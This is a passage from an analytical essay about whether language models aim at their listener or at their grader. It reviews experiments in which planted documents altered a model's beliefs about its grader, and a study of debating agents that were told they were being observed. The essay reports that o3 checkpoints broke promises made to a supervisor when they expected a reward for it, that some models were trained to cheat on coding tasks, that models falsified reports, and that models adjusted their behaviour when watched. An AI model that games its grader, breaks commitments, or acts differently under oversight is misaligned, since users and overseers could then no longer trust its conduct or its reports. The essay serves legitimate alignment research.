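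No rater judged whether these descriptions were pleasant, so the complaint that a model only optimises for approval does not apply to this training. A critic could still say that the speaker only optimises for comprehension, but that is a weaker complaint, because anyone who addresses a listener is trying to be understood. However, rewarding a network for a result does not ensure that it aims at that result, as with the network that ran past the coin. The speaker may simply have learned which kinds of phrase go with which positions in a photograph.

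Once trained, the speaker also receives only the photograph and the box, and nothing about the person who will hear the description. If someone hears "Bottom-left" and looks at the wrong bowl, the speaker cannot detect the mistake and adds nothing. It resembles a road sign that engineers have tested on many drivers, which suits drivers in general but doesn't change for one who has misread it. The training therefore brings the speaker closer to (a) only for a typical listener, and gives little evidence of (b).

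While talking, people watch where their listeners look. A model could do the same if it received a listener's eye movements as it spoke. If it added "the one with the sauce" when someone looked at the wrong bowl, and stopped as soon as they found the right one, that would be clear evidence of (a). If it also found new ways to help when familiar phrases failed, the best explanation might be that it was aiming to make this person understand.

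Finding an object is a simple kind of understanding. Understanding feedback on a poem takes more, because the poet can look at the last stanza without seeing what is wrong with it. A comparable reward for this feedback would depend on whether the poet could later explain the problem or avoid it in a new poem. Training on that reward would favour telling the poet what is wrong with the ending, even when a rater would have preferred praise.

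## Whether models write for the listener or for the grader

Language exams often ask candidates to write a letter, such as one telling a friend called Anna how to get from the station to a party. The candidate greets Anna and answers her questions, but Anna does not exist. The candidate includes a conditional sentence because examiners give marks for conditionals, and would lose no marks if the directions were wrong.

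A chat model's reply could be like that letter. It might refer to "your poem" throughout while its content depends on a prediction of what a grader would reward. Unlike Anna, the user who wrote the poem is real and may act on the reply. Experiments on flattery can't show whether this happens, because users and past raters tend to favour the same replies. A better test changes the model's information about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

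### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, published such a test in July 2026. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader prefers. They measure this as causal sensitivity, meaning how much the behaviour changes when the beliefs change. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking, since the network that ran past the coin had earned them without any representation of a grader. They also expect reward-seeking to vary with the situation, so the same model might think about graders when it writes programs and about the user's satisfaction when it chats.

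The two copies of the model learned their opposite beliefs about the grader and a rival party from invented documents. There were about 4,600 documents for each preference, including style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts. In one transcript, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotation marks as a matter of company values. The documents never showed a model acting on anyone's preference, because the copies might then have imitated that behaviour.

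Putting these claims in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but they were false and rather odd, so a capable model might have treated them as untrue or as part of a test.

The preferences concerned three matters of programming style that have no right answer. One was whether to build a list in a single compact line or in a step-by-step loop. For this choice, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of compact lists when the grader wants them and the rival wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the rival wants compact lists

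If the first copy writes compact lists 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero could mean that neither party influences the model or that both influence it equally. The grader's rivals were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it.

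### What changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, then gave the copies 14 programming tests.

On average, the grader's advantage over each of the three rivals grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints (estimated probability practically 1). The gaps between the rivals themselves changed much less. The grader's gains were clear on short programming exercises but uneven elsewhere. On a test that combined programming with moral dilemmas, its advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

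In another experiment, the documents created a conflict between honesty and finishing the job. The model needed a certain tool for a programming task, but could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
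|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It mostly stopped after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets made honesty more salient. The difference in behaviour between the two sets was also larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

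Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that made them cheat on programming tasks. On the choice between compact lists and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood's earlier judgement that it had learned to cheat more strongly, which is mild evidence that the method measures something real.

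### Other explanations for the gap

The average gap might have grown because later checkpoints remembered the documents better, since they mentioned the planted preferences more often in their written reasoning. But when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. This left very few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the growth either, and the gap grew both in plain percentages and on the logarithmic scale they used for the averages.

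They also asked early and late checkpoints how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint judged them slightly less realistic, by a similar amount for every party. Another possible explanation is that a model that had become a better programmer might think of graders more readily, because graders have more to do with programming than users or laws do. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide to test this, but have not yet done so.

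The method was less reliable for one of the models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a known party. This model was trained to please users, but it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b's existing preference for the grader. The training did move the model towards users, but the result is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. If the documents about graders were more persuasive, they could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but they would not easily explain why it grew.

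Some readers of the study have suggested that the effect comes from school material in the text that base models learn from, which is full of exams, mark schemes and pupils working out what the teacher wants. An instruction to solve a problem correctly resembles that material, so it might evoke the idea of a grader, and training with rewards would then strengthen that idea wherever it increased the reward.

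The idea may well come from school text, but that text alone can't explain the growth, because all four checkpoints had learned from it before the run began. And even if a model learned to please its grader from stories about pupils, it is still pleasing its grader. Researchers could test whether school text is the source by removing it from the training data.

Another criticism is that the o3 checkpoints lacked safety training, which might have taught them to give more weight to developers or users. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b had safety training and still favoured the grader, though far less than the version trained to cheat. So safety training does not necessarily remove the preference, but the figures for the o3 checkpoints may not apply to the models people use.

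A third objection, raised by one critic, is that current models seldom try to work out what a grader would want during ordinary work. Users mostly notice fixed habits, such as stock phrases that keep appearing even after the user has explained why they are annoying and the model has agreed. Rewards may have created these habits, but the habits no longer adapt to what a grader or a listener wants. One of the researchers replied that the experiment shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The critic accepted this but thought it happened mainly in situations that look like graded exercises.

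Højmark and colleagues' view of reward-seeking allows for this. A user's request for an opinion on their poem looks much less like an exercise than a short programming problem does, so the researchers' figures are poor evidence of how a model treats that user.

### Why written reasoning is a poor measure

Developers and outside evaluators have seen models from several companies reason in writing about what a grader probably wants, often at intermediate stages of training. Counting such passages may miss some cases, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

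In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of a grader. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

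A model might notice a grader without trying to please it. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did. The changes were mostly in habits of style and presentation, and the representation was less active in ordinary use than in training.

Written reasoning can also mislead even when it mentions a grader. A model may discuss several parties' wishes at length without making clear which party's wishes decided its action. On most groups of tests, the amount of written reasoning aimed at graders stayed roughly level between the early and late o3 checkpoints, so someone who relied on that measure would have missed the growth that the planted beliefs revealed.

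Planted beliefs may eventually stop working too. Højmark and colleagues looked for signs of disbelief in about 80,000 answers and found one answer in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a distraction. They acknowledge that a model could doubt the documents without saying so, and that more capable models may do this more often.

### Debaters with an observer

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each debate, four agents, all using GPT-5.2, spoke in turn for ten rounds. The researchers varied only what they told the agents about who was watching, and ran 20 debates for each version.

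The main measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. The table shows how much this ratio rose, on average, between the first and last rounds.

| What the agents heard | Rise in vocabulary ratio | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
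| You are under observation and evaluation (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is observing and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not evaluating you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this "functional strategic action", meaning that the agents adjusted the form of what they said to how others would receive it, whether or not they had any intentions. They found that the arguments were equally sophisticated in every condition, but agents under observation were more likely to use numbered lists and bold headings. The emotional tone did not differ reliably.

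The vocabulary result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the instructions made no difference, chance would produce variation this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). When Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compared the conditions in pairs, only the first and last rows of the table differed reliably. Debates with and without observation did not differ reliably, and that comparison matters most for whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. There is also no good evidence that human observers had more effect than an automated one.

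Longer texts tend to have a lower ratio because they repeat more words, which complicates the comparison. The agents with an audience wrote the longest messages, and their ratio rose the least. Their messages were only about 3% longer on average, which would probably lower the ratio slightly. But the study compares the first round with the last, so it matters more whether messages grew or shrank during the debate, and an average over all ten rounds can't show that.

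Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report a second run of four conditions with almost identical averages, three of which matched the first run's to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that averages from independent runs of 20 debates would typically differ by one or two points. Such close agreement is hard to explain if the runs were independent, so the repetition adds little support.

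The difference in length is much clearer statistically (p < 0.001), but the wording of the instructions alone may explain it. In the text that models learn from, writers who mention an audience often explain themselves at greater length, and talk of strict evaluation often accompanies formal prose. A model could reproduce these associations without considering how anyone would receive its words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo reply that the "nobody is observing" instructions used much the same words as the observation instructions, only negated, yet the vocabulary ratio rose less. But this difference was not reliable, and a good predictor of text would also be expected to write differently after "not".

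Even if the adjustment in the debates is real, Bell's term "audience design" describes it better than the stronger word "strategic". A lecturer who speaks more formally once a camera is running may still be offering the students reasons they can check, and Habermas would not call that strategic. The agents learned that someone was watching but not what the observer preferred, so the study can't show whether they were seeking approval.

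### Speaking to one person while another keeps the score

A teacher being observed by an inspector is still teaching the children if she changes the lesson when they are confused. Similarly, an examiner with a checklist may grade a medical student while an actor plays the patient. Asking whether the patient has any questions may earn a mark, but a student who then notices that the patient looks lost and explains the treatment again is responding to the patient.

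A model's sensitivity to its grader doesn't show that it fails to address the user. To show such a failure, an experiment would have to find that the user's confusion changed the reply only when the model predicted that a grader would take it into account.

The experiments by Højmark and colleagues show that a grader's supposed preferences can outweigh those of other parties. They do not show that these preferences outweigh a particular listener's need to understand, because the choice between single and double quotation marks does not affect anyone's understanding. The users in their documents were also the worldwide community of people who program with language models, not the person who had set the task.

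The broken promises have more to do with answerability. A promise gives its recipient a claim on the speaker, and an answerable speaker treats that claim as a reason to keep the promise. The supervisor had the same claim in both conditions, yet the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time in one and 87% in the other. When it kept its promise, the grader's supposed preference seems to have been a large part of the reason. The model resembles Darwall's careful walker, who avoids stepping on other people's feet but thinks nobody has the right to demand it, except that the model also breaks promises when it expects a reward for doing so.

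The same promises are weaker evidence against the idea that the model was communicating. The model needed the supervisor to accept its promise in order to get the permissions. A person who lied for that reason would still be speaking to the supervisor and would want the supervisor to understand. The model may have been aiming for the same effect, or it may only have produced the sentence that the task required. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the same words would obtain the permissions either way.

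Even if developers rewarded a model only for being understood, its help might still depend on what it believes about the grader. It would then resemble a teacher who checks whether the class is following only during inspection week. The teacher is talking to the pupils that week, and they learn something, but they would have to see an ordinary week to find out whether the teacher cares if they understand.
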